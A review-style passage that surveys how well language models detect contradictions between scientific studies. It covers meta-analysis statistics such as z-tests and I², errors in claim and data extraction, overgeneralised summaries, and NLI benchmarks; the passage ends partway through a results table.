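# Reliability of language models at detecting contradictions across a scientific literature

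## What counts as a contradiction between studies?

Scientists, doctors and patients now ask language models (LLMs) such as GPT or Claude what the research on a question shows, and the studies behind the answer often disagree. One trial of a drug may end with fewer strokes among the treated patients, another with more, and a third with no clear difference. A model misleads the person who asked if it mentions only the favourable trial, or if it reports a controversy when the trials are compatible. To measure how often models make either mistake, we first need to define a contradiction. Medicine, which supplies most of the evidence on this subject, has developed methods for deciding whether studies contradict each other.

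### How reviewers combine studies

Systematic reviews are the most trusted summaries of medical evidence. A review team fixes a protocol in advance, searches for all the relevant studies, selects those that meet set criteria, appraises their quality and combines their results. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) notes that this often takes more than a year, and that some of the evidence can be out of date by the time the team finishes. Many questions have no systematic review, which *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* gives as one reason to build tools that find conflicting claims automatically.

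The team states its question in four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). For example, it might ask whether 10 mg a day of a certain drug (intervention) prevents more strokes (outcome) than a placebo (comparator) in adults with an irregular heartbeat (population).

If the studies are similar enough on these four parts, the team can combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe the methods in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, part of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of researchers whose standards many reviewers follow. Most of these methods are variations on a weighted average. A very common version weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. Large, precise trials therefore count for more. Deeks and colleagues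 say that one reason to do a meta-analysis is to settle controversies between apparently conflicting studies, and they require the studies to be similar on the PICO parts.

Reviewers then rate how sure they are of the combined estimate, usually on the GRADE scale of high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Unexplained disagreement among the studies is one reason to lower the rating, so a reviewer who overlooks a conflict can reach the wrong answer and also rate its certainty too high.

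### Conflicts between studies and conflicts with a source

Here, a claim is one checkable statement of a finding, with the conditions under which it is said to hold. "The drug prevents strokes" hardly qualifies, because it leaves out the dose, the patients and the comparator.

Two studies contradict each other when they make claims about comparable conditions that cannot both be true. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely case from cancer research. In 2010 one group linked the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours to longer survival, but a year later another group linked high levels of the same protein to shorter survival. Both groups used tissue microarrays, which are slides that hold samples from many tumours.

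An apparent contradiction is a pair of claims that sound opposed but are compatible. This can happen because the studies' conditions differ. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a drug raises a protein in one paper and lowers it in another. Both reports could be true if the dose, tissue, time point or measurement differed. In other cases, the conditions match and the results are statistically compatible.

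When a summary contradicts its source, the error is in the summary and is separate from any contradiction between studies. Suppose a trial's data are compatible with anything from a 30% fall in strokes to a 16% rise, and a model writes that the trial proved the drug useless. That sentence contradicts the trial, even if every study in the literature agrees.

Researchers use "contradiction" and "apparent contradiction" inconsistently. Rosemblat, Fiszman and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions in the biomedical literature*, describe claims that "seemingly disagree" and look for study characteristics that may explain why. Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, label pairs of claims contradictory and then explain them by differences in population, dosage or outcome measure. Under the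 stricter definition, a pair is only an apparent contradiction if such a difference allows both claims to be true. Counts of contradictions from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Three invented trials

Suppose three trials test whether the same drug prevents strokes better than placebo. The risk ratio is the risk of stroke in the treated group divided by the risk in the placebo group, so a value below 1 favours the drug. The 95% interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" when this interval excludes 1.

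| Trial | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Log risk ratio | Standard error of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | −0.288 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16) | −0.105 | 0.129 |
| C | 1.30 (1.05 to 1.61) | 0.262 | 0.109 |

Trial A's result is statistically significant and trial B's is not. A's abstract would probably report that the drug prevents strokes, and B's that it made no significant difference. These two statements seem to contradict each other.

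*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives a calculation for testing whether two risk ratios differ. It uses logarithms because the logs of ratios follow a normal distribution more closely than the ratios themselves. The standard error of each log risk ratio is the width of its 95% confidence interval on the log scale divided by 2 × 1.96. The difference between the two log risk ratios has a standard error equal to the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z. If the true effects were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in twenty.

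For A and B, d is 0.182 and its standard error is 0.172, which gives a z of about 1.06. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide nearly 30% of the time. The trials therefore do not conflict, but this does not show that they agree. The ratio between their two risk ratios is 1.20, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.68, so a moderate real difference is still possible. Altman and Bland warn that such tests have limited power, even when each estimate combines several studies.

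The mistake of reading a conflict into A and B is common enough that Cochrane requires a formal test whenever reviewers compare subgroups of patients, and calls conclusions based on differing significance levels potentially "very misleading". *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* (McCormack, Vandermeer and Allan, 2013) compares five meta-analyses on whether statins lower mortality in people with no history of cardiovascular disease. Three teams concluded that they do and two found no such benefit, although all five risk ratios lay between 0.86 and 0.93, and the upper limits of their confidence intervals between 0.96 and 1.01. The teams' conclusions depended on which side of 1 the upper limit fell. The paper also mentions two meta-analyses of aspirin that reported the identical result, 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00), but drew different conclusions from it.

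Models learn from this literature, and some have learned to treat p = 0.05 as a sharp dividing line. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) told thirteen models, the newest from January 2025, that 52% of patients recovered on one drug and 44% on another. They varied only the p-value, the usual measure of significance, and asked which drug gave a new patient the better chance. Every ChatGPT version they tried answered differently when the p-value moved from 0.049 to 0.051, although the evidence had barely changed. Reminding the models in the prompt not to base conclusions on a threshold did not fix this. In the later *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, six model configurations rejected most of 25 false statements about statistics. They made far fewer errors when they saw one statement at a time. But their explanations still often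 relied on thresholds, which matters because research summaries consist mostly of explanation.

Trial C differs from trial A by 0.550 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.158, so z is about 3.5. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one of every two thousand comparisons. C also differs from B, with a z of about 2.2, even though their intervals overlap between 1.05 and 1.16, so checking whether two intervals overlap can't replace the test.

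Even when z is large, two trials may not contradict each other. If A and C gave the same dose to similar patients for a similar time, then "this dose prevents strokes" and "this dose causes strokes" cannot both be true, and at least one trial is wrong because of bias or chance. But suppose the drug thins the blood, and A used 10 mg a day while C used 40 mg. The trials could both be right, because the low dose might prevent clots while the high dose causes bleeding in the brain, which also counts as a stroke.

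However, such explanations are easy to find. Deeks and colleagues observe that almost any study differs from the others in at least one characteristic, and they treat explanations that reviewers devise after seeing the results as hypotheses at best. Before accepting the dose explanation, a careful reader would want a trial that compared the two doses directly, or a protocol that named dose in advance as a likely cause of differences. A model that can always find some difference in conditions will also explain away real contradictions.

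### Heterogeneity and I²

Reviewers usually assess how much results vary across a whole set of trials rather than comparing trials in pairs. They call variation beyond what chance would produce "heterogeneity". Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022) distinguishes statistical heterogeneity, the excess variation in results, from clinical differences, such as who took part, and from methodological differences.

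The calculation starts with Q. For each study, take the distance between its result and the weighted average, square it and multiply by the study's weight; Q is the sum. With k studies, chance alone would give a Q of about k − 1. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that level:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Negative values count as zero. I² estimates what percentage of the variability in the results comes from heterogeneity and not from sampling error.

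Trials A and B together have a Q of 1.12, an I² of 11% and a combined risk ratio of 0.81 (0.69 to 0.96). The "negative" trial B is therefore part of a positive pooled result, and a model that reported A and B as conflicting would contradict any review that pooled them. Adding trial C raises Q to 12.6, I² to 84% and the combined risk ratio to 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11). An I² between 75% and 100% is "considerable" heterogeneity in the rough guide from Deeks and colleagues.

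Readers of a summary built on the figure of 0.97 would conclude that the drug has almost no effect. If dose explains the split, that conclusion is wrong at both doses, because 10 mg helps and 40 mg harms. Deeks and colleagues caution that an average like this may describe an effect found in no actual population, and they consider leaving the studies uncombined one proper response. A random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, widens the interval to between 0.69 and 1.34 but barely changes the average, at 0.96. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty but does not reveal the role of dose.

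I² is a proportion, so very large trials can produce a high value from differences too small to matter to a patient. With only three trials, the figure is unstable. It also doesn't identify the cause of the variation, so a person or a system has to go back to the studies to find it.

### The work of answering from many studies

A system that answers a question from a body of research has six things to do:

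1. Find the studies. If the search misses trial C, the answer will look harmonious however well the rest goes.
2. Extract the claims, together with their conditions. People slip here too: Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that puts errors in around 15% of the data items in systematic reviews, most of them minor.
3. Decide which claims are comparable, which comes down to matching population, intervention, comparator and outcome.
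4. Judge the relation between comparable claims. They may agree, contradict each other or differ by no more than chance allows.
5. Weigh the evidence, since a large and careful trial deserves more trust than a small and biased one.
6. Word the conclusion so that its strength fits the certainty of the evidence.

An error at one step in this list affects the steps after it. If a model drops "40 mg" while extracting the claim from trial C, it will treat A and C as comparable, find a contradiction and report a controversy, and each of those later decisions will be reasonable given the incomplete claim. Tests seldom cover all the steps. Zeevi and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for checking scientific claims start by supplying a claim, a paper or both, so they do not isolate the decision about which findings belong together. DrugCon, a system built by Lan and colleagues, covers the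 middle steps. It extracts conclusions from the abstracts of randomised trials, links those about the same drug and disease, detects contradictions among them and looks for an explanation.

Researchers usually score systems that detect contradictions by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a collection of papers contains 100 real contradictions, and a system flags 80 pairs of claims, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions, here 60/80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the system found, here 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

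DrugCon reaches an F1 of 0.744 on a benchmark of 542 contradictory pairs. This score doesn't show the balance between precision and recall, since a precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.61 would give almost the same F1 as 0.744 on both. A reviewer who intends to check every flag by hand can tolerate low precision, but a patient who reads only the finished summary can't notice false flags or missed contradictions. Precision also falls when real contradictions are rare among the pairs a system examines.

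There are very many pairs of claims to compare. Skarlinski and colleagues, at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, extracted 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers. Comparing each claim with every other would take about 5 million comparisons. A person who spent one minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 42 years, and 93 papers are a tiny fraction of the biology literature. Skarlinski and colleagues call this a "many versus many" problem and consider it infeasible for people.

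Software also has to limit how many comparisons it makes. Lan and colleagues applied DrugCon to 224,756 trial abstracts, which would form about 25 billion pairs, and the system avoids most of them by comparing only claims about the same drug and disease. ContraCrow, the FutureHouse system, takes one claim at a time and searches the literature for evidence against it. Both shortcuts make the task manageable but reduce recall. A contradiction goes unnoticed if the system fails to match two names for the same drug, or if the search does not find the opposing study.

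## What is lost when a model extracts claims and data from papers?

Leaving out one condition of a claim, such as the dose in trial C, can create a false conflict later. Models extract findings from papers in two ways. In claim extraction, a model turns prose into separate statements, as FutureHouse's system did with biology papers. In data extraction, the model fills in a review team's form, with fields such as the number of patients, the dose and the result.

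### From a sentence to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system built at Microsoft Research to extract claims from chatbot answers so that other software can check them. Its steps also suit scientific abstracts.

For an example, take a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, whose conclusion Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote. It reports that 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin, and had no effect on body mass index (BMI). Claimify's steps would treat this sentence as follows:

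1. The program splits the text into sentences and keeps the neighbouring ones as context.
2. A model decides whether each sentence contains anything that someone could check, and cuts the rest. The dulaglutide sentence survives whole, but a remark that the results are encouraging would not.
3. The model looks for ambiguity. "0.75 or 1.5 mg" might mean that each dose beat placebo, or only that the two dose groups did so together. If the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear.
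4. The model breaks the sentence into claims, one about blood sugar and one about BMI, and restores the context that each needs. The BMI claim needs the dose, the patients, the comparator and the 26 weeks, all of which stand in the other half of the sentence. Claimify puts inferred context in brackets, because it is less reliable than what the source states outright.

Researchers call the repair in step 4 decontextualisation. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) defines it as rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand and verify it without the surrounding text. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's answers to scientific papers, makes it one of five requirements for a claim. The claim must also be a statement, make a single assertion, be checkable and be faithful to the source.

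The table below shows how a failed repair can lead to a faulty comparison. The findings in the third column and the drug in the last row are invented.

| Finding in the paper | What the extracted claim leaves out | Finding in another paper | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide at 0.75 or 1.5 mg had no effect on BMI in young people | The dose and the population | A higher dose lowered BMI in adults | A false conflict |
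| The same | The whole BMI finding | The same doses lowered BMI in similar young people | A real conflict goes unnoticed |
| After hip or knee replacement, aspirin led to more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin | The comparator | Aspirin led to fewer clots than placebo | A false conflict |
| A drug may raise the risk of falls | "May" | The drug does not raise the risk of falls | A false conflict |

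Models can also add hedges. Two claims that both say "may" can hardly contradict each other, so this hides real disagreement.

Several such losses can happen at once. When Peters and Chin-Yee had Llama 3.3 summarise the dulaglutide abstract, the model called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo comparison, the 26-week timeframe and the BMI result, and added a general claim that the drug was safe.

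Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list of claims by three standards. The claims must be true if the source is true (entailment), capture everything checkable in the source (coverage), and include enough context. A list without the BMI finding would pass on entailment but fail on coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson do not score how finely a system splits its claims, because splitting has no natural stopping point. Someone could keep dividing the dulaglutide sentence until "the trial lasted 26 weeks" became a separate claim, which would be true but useless.

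Metropolitansky and Larson think people's opinions about how much context a claim needs are too subjective, so they test whether the missing context changes a fact-checker's verdict. They write the fullest possible version of the claim, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. In their example, a man defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and call it false. A similar test would suit contradictions between studies, where a missing condition matters if restoring it changes whether two claims conflict.

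A model can extract a claim accurately from an abstract that overstates the finding. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Systems that work from abstracts, such as DrugCon, therefore risk collecting stronger claims than those in the papers' discussions.

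### People and models as data extractors

People make many errors when they extract data. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found six studies of the problem. In one of them, by Horton and colleagues, reviewers typically recorded wrong values for 14% to 16% of items (Tahmasebi and colleagues cite about 15%) and left out another 10% to 12%, so about a quarter of the items had some error. Experienced reviewers worked faster than novices but were no more accurate.

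Trial results seem to be the hardest data to extract accurately. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites error rates as high as 77% for outcome data. Such errors can carry through to a review's figures. Gøtzsche and colleagues checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two results was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the pooled result was off by as much in seven of ten such meta-analyses. But Jones and colleagues, who found errors in half of the reviews they checked, reported that none changed a review's conclusions.

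One way to reduce errors is to have two people extract data from each paper independently. In a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues, this produced fewer errors than having a second person check the first person's work, but it took 49 minutes longer on average. Several teams have therefore tried using a model as one of the two extractors.

On average, the models extracted data well. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports precision, recall and F1 between 88.8% and 92.2% for ChatGPT and Elicit, an AI research tool. Invented answers made up 4% of the data. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports 91% agreement with human extractors in one health review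 and 89% in another. Using the model saved 22 minutes per study, even counting the time a person spent checking its output.

Average scores obscure weaker performance on outcome data, which meta-analyses depend on. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* covers 36 clinical studies. For background items, Claude 3 Sonnet made no error in 92% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 90% and ChatGPT-4o in 82%. For outcome data, ChatGPT-4o made no error in only 64% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step or review their own answers changed the background scores by at most about three points. In the second-rater test, ChatGPT-4o also did worse on outcomes, and it gave more false answers when the paper did not report the item.

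The lowest scores come from *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics. Mean accuracy was 73%, and no study had all its items extracted correctly. The AI got a quarter of the cost figures wrong and missed 18% of the patient characteristics, which are needed to determine whether two studies cover comparable people.

Most of the models in these trials date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Still, error rates of 5% to 10% for models and 15% to 25% for people are not enough to conclude that models are more accurate, because the teams defined errors differently and several graded the model against human extraction, which has errors of its own.

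A trial by Gartlehner and colleagues (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it measured people working with and without a model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 63 studies, people extracted data slightly more accurately with Claude's help (91%) than without it (89%).

### Facts are easier to extract than judgements

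Cinar and colleagues ran a much larger test on 536 papers about agent-based models of COVID-19, which simulate many virtual people moving about and infecting one another. A human team had spent about a year recording 21 fields for each paper. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 filled in the same fields from the full papers, for under $10 per model. On average, GPT-4.1 matched the human dataset 78% of the time and GPT-5 82%, but the scores varied widely by field.

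| Field | GPT-4.1 and human data | GPT-5 and human data | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a standard documentation protocol | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Applies to a specific region | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Builds on an existing simulation | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| How the authors evaluated the simulation | 54% | 71% | 62% |
| Authors' sub-disciplines | 32% | 37% | 49% |

The fields near the top usually have an answer somewhere in the text. Those near the bottom require judgement, often with several boxes to tick, and people may find them hard too. The field for whether the authors state the purpose of their simulation had a perfect score, but the human answer was "yes" for all 536 papers, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

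GPT-5's 82% isn't directly comparable to the 74% agreement between pairs of human reviewers, because the 74% describes their answers before a third person settled the differences. If that person always sided with one of the two, the average reviewer matched the final dataset on 87% of entries (the 74% plus half of the remaining 26%). By that estimate, GPT-5 was a little worse than one trained reviewer, although its score includes credit for partly correct answers.

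Cinar and colleagues suggest using agreement between models to decide what people should check, though they have not shown that this works. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 often disagreed about sub-disciplines, which is a reason not to rely on either there. On whether a paper builds on an existing simulation, the models agreed with each other more than with the human data, so the human data may contain mistakes. But both models come from OpenAI and read the papers through the same software, so they may also agree because they share an error.

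### Omissions outnumber inventions

Free-text answers make it easier to see what a model leaves out. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice can cause breast cancer. The evidence on this question conflicts. The models answered 77 questions about each paper, and three experts from a panel of seven answered those that needed specialist knowledge.

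Overall, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more lenient. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but Pro decided that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and Flash decided that it met all ten.

Kokkas and colleagues then compared 75 free-text answers from each model with a reference answer that merged the three experts' responses.

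| Model | Answers with omissions | Answers with inventions or distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 |

The omissions are less serious than they seem from the counts, because most were minor and a single expert would also fall short of an answer that combines points from three people. Depending on the model, 51 to 62 of the 75 answers also included correct information from the paper that the experts had not mentioned.

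The serious omissions concerned methods. The models often didn't mention the sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the paper. A system needs these details to decide whether two studies are comparable and how much weight each deserves. A check for invented statements won't find these omissions, because every sentence in an incomplete answer can accurately reflect the paper.

Invented claims were rare but could do more harm. GPT-5 Nano misread a table of counts and wrongly reported that a study lacked appropriate controls, which it called a critical flaw. A reviewer who believed this would discount a sound study. GPT-5 made no such errors in these answers, but it was not perfectly consistent. When Kokkas and colleagues asked it eight questions about each of two papers 30 times, about 92% of its answers stayed the same.

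### Broader and surer than the source

A summary can also keep a finding and stretch it. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of them also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three conditions:

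- It described a whole category without saying how many of its members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a past result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were twice those for the original abstracts. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, while the odds for Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times those for the originals. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds were nearly five times those for the experts (4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

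Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows the share of summaries with generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the original abstracts had such conclusions.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
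| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

This is a strict measure. A trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not" increase them. This change of tense counts as a broader claim, though many readers would hardly notice it. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Other changes were clearly serious. An abstract reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully, but DeepSeek called it a safe and effective treatment.

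Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, since the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that models overestimate the credibility of sweeping statements. It advises caution with summaries from ChatGPT-5.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related problem. They measured changes in how certain a text sounds rather than how widely its conclusion applies, so this is not a direct replication. Five models paraphrased sentences reporting scientific findings, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. Between 38% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Across the scientific tasks, three of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it, and the other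 two were roughly balanced.

Larger models still changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as newspaper reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did so in 46% of cases, and its smallest version in 44%. News stories by human writers about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, although those writers had not been told to preserve the meaning of a single sentence.

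The test on whole abstracts is closer to what a synthesis system does. Across 500 abstracts, the five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because Belem and colleagues did not validate the judge as thoroughly on longer texts. Even for single sentences, people agreed only weakly about which version sounded more certain.

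Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Unlike in the earlier study, the instructions helped. Changes in certainty fell from 51% to 40% in paraphrases, and increases became about as common as decreases. That removes the average bias, but many individual claims are still wrong, and a search for contradictions compares individual claims. The studies also had different results when the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was set to zero. This reduced overgeneralisation for Peters and Chin-Yee but increased changes in certainty for Belem and colleagues.

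A synthesis system may rewrite a finding several times before it reaches the report. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, most of the change in scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but sentences from radiology reports kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

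## Can models recognise a contradiction between two passages?

When two findings have already been extracted and paired, a system only has to decide how they relate. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, describe it as inferring whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

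### How a model labels a pair

An NLI classifier is usually a small language model that does nothing else. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it further on pairs that people have labelled. It then handles a new pair as follows:

1. The program joins the two texts, with a marker between them, so that the model can relate the words of one to the words of the other.
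2. The model gives each label a score, for example 1.5 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for support.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the three results, which here gives 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06.
4. The program picks the most probable label, or flags a contradiction only above some threshold.

A high threshold for flagging contradictions reduces false alarms but misses more real contradictions. *BioMamba*, which checks machine-written hospital discharge notes against the admission notes, counts a contradiction only if two classifiers both give it a probability above 0.7. This rule would not flag the pair in the example.

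A general-purpose model such as GPT needs no special training to check two passages for a contradiction. The user writes an instruction that defines the labels, pastes in both texts and asks for a verdict. The model can handle longer texts than the older classifiers, and the user can define a contradiction as strictly as a reviewer would want.

Neither method tests statistically whether two results conflict, so either could flag the abstracts of trials A and B from the first section as contradictory, even though their numbers are compatible.

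### Older collections of pairs

Alamri and Stevenson published ManConCorpus in 2016, in *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts*. It contains 24 questions about cardiovascular disease from systematic reviews, and 259 abstracts that address them. Each claim is labelled by the answer it gives, and two claims that give opposite answers to the same question form a contradictory pair. Developers score a classifier on how well it separates these pairs from the rest.

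PubMedBERT, a small model trained on biomedical papers, reached an F1 of 97% on this corpus (Kahanda, 2025, *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*). Kahanda calls the result preliminary and says other health topics still need testing. There are several reasons to expect lower scores elsewhere.

The corpus has about 11 abstracts per question. Eleven claims can form 55 pairs, and each claim appears in ten of them. If a developer assigns pairs to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test sentence will also appear in the training set. The classifier can then learn which side of the question each sentence supports without learning to compare sentences. Kahanda's short summary doesn't describe the split, so the size of this effect is unknown.

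The pairs are also easier than those in a real literature because a review team has already matched them by topic. Claims about the same question tend to name the same drug and outcome, so a phrase such as "did not reduce" reveals much of the answer. In a new field, two papers may use different names for the same drug or measure different outcomes.

Sosa, Suresh and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature* (2023). They sampled 1,000 pairs of claims from papers about COVID-19. Both claims in a pair had to mention at least one of seven treatments, such as remdesivir or vitamin D, and relate to a topic such as mortality or toxicity. Annotators with clinical training labelled the pairs. Sosa and colleagues then discarded about a fifth of the pairs so that no claim appeared in both the training and the test data.

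Their best classifier was also a version of PubMedBERT, trained on data that included ManConCorpus and some of the new COVID-19 pairs. It reached an F1 of 0.690 and found 12 of the 21 contradictions in the test set. Changing the training order so that the COVID-19 pairs came first and general English came last lowered F1 to 0.428.

Sosa and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was given only one claim from each pair. One claim isn't enough to tell whether a pair is contradictory, yet this version had an F1 of 0.485 and found four of the contradictions. Some of the model's apparent ability to compare claims may therefore come from the wording of a single claim.

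The classifier was still useful for exploring the literature. Sosa and colleagues ran it on 5,336 pairs of claims about remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine from 50 papers, and it flagged 322 as contradictory. One trial had found that remdesivir did not significantly reduce the amount of virus in patients' airways, and the classifier flagged claims from 19 papers as contradicting it. One of these papers reported that the drug reduced lung damage in macaques, and another that hospitalised patients did better on it than on placebo. Both findings could be true alongside the trial's, since the first concerns another species and the second may concern a different outcome. An expert would want to see all the flagged claims, but as leads to follow up rather than as a count of contradictions.

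SciFact, which Wadden and colleagues published in 2020, contains 1,409 claims that come from sentences in which researchers cite other papers. For each claim, a system has to find relevant abstracts, decide whether each one supports or refutes the claim, and identify the sentences that justify the decision. CLIMATE-FEVER has a similar format, with climate claims from the news and evidence from Wikipedia.

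Some collections contain artificial contradictions. Maab and Yamagishi had GPT-4 extract claims from papers on language processing and write logically opposite versions to serve as refuted claims. This method produces many examples with known answers. But a deliberately reversed claim usually contradicts the original more directly than one research team's findings contradict another's, so success on these pairs may not carry over to real disagreements.

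### Newer models still miss contradictions

The supplement *Contradiction recall ladder data* compares several methods on a test set with 23 known contradictions.

| Method | Contradictions found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Person reviewing known contradictions | 13 |
| GLM-5.1, simple prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, simple prompt | 4 |
| DeepSeek, simple prompt | 3 |
| GLM-5.1, structured prompt | 3 |
| PubMedBERT trained on medical NLI | 2 |
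| DeepSeek, structured prompt | 1 |

The person had an advantage, because the models worked through the full set without being told where the contradictions were. The sample is also very small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's recall runs from 7% to 37%. The results are too imprecise to rank the models, but they make a recall near 97% unlikely. More elaborate prompts didn't help either model tested with them.

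*Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis*, from the same project, reports that the software had cut off the relevant part of the evidence in four or five of each model's misses. In the other 10 to 14, the model was given the contradictory text but did not recognise the contradiction. Excluding the truncated cases raises GPT-5.5's recall only to a little over a fifth.

### Which document does the model follow?

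A model that answers questions from retrieved documents also has to handle disagreements between them. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in December 2025, tests this with 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help you lose weight, and 920 pairs of web pages that take opposite sides. The pages come from a series of search-engine evaluations on health misinformation, for which assessors had judged them. The "correct" page in each pair is the one that agrees with the scientific evidence. Pages average 2,347 words, and none appears twice.

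The models answered yes or no in five conditions: from memory, with the correct page, with the wrong page, and with both pages, once in each order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu later repeated the test on six small open models in *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Memory only | Correct page | Wrong page | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
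|---|---|---|---|---|---|
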